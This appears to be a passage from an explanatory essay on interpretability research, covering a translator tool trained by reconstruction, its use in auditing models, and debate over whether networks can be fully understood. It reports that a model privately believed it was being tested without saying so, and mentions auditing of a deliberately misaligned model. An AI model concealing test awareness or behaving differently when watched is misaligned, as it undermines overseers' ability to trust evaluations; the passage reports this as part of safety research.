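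3. A second copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers.
4. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to carry real information.

During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases where the model believed it was being tested but hadn't said so. In another experiment, auditing agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model more successfully with the tool than without it. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward descriptions that are true or easy to understand. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The tool is also trained from two copies of the model under study, so each new model probably needs a new translator, which adds recurring work.

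Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, December 2025). Two leading teams have put less weight on a complete explanation, which is some evidence that the stock is large and weaker evidence that it is infinite. A team that expects dangerous systems within a few years has good reason to choose projects that produce results in 18 months, even if it believes a 15-year project would succeed.

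Some researchers have not given up on the larger aim. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks hopelessly tangle unrelated ideas. In an early image model, researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons (the computing nodes) in the last layer. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. He thinks people can now understand most neurons in models with trillions of adjustable connections.

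He presents this as a working hypothesis, and knowing what each neuron responds to is a long way from knowing what a whole network will do. But if he is right, researchers could study each new network directly instead of first training a second model to untangle it. The effort needed to understand each additional model might then fall quickly enough for the total effort to have a limit.
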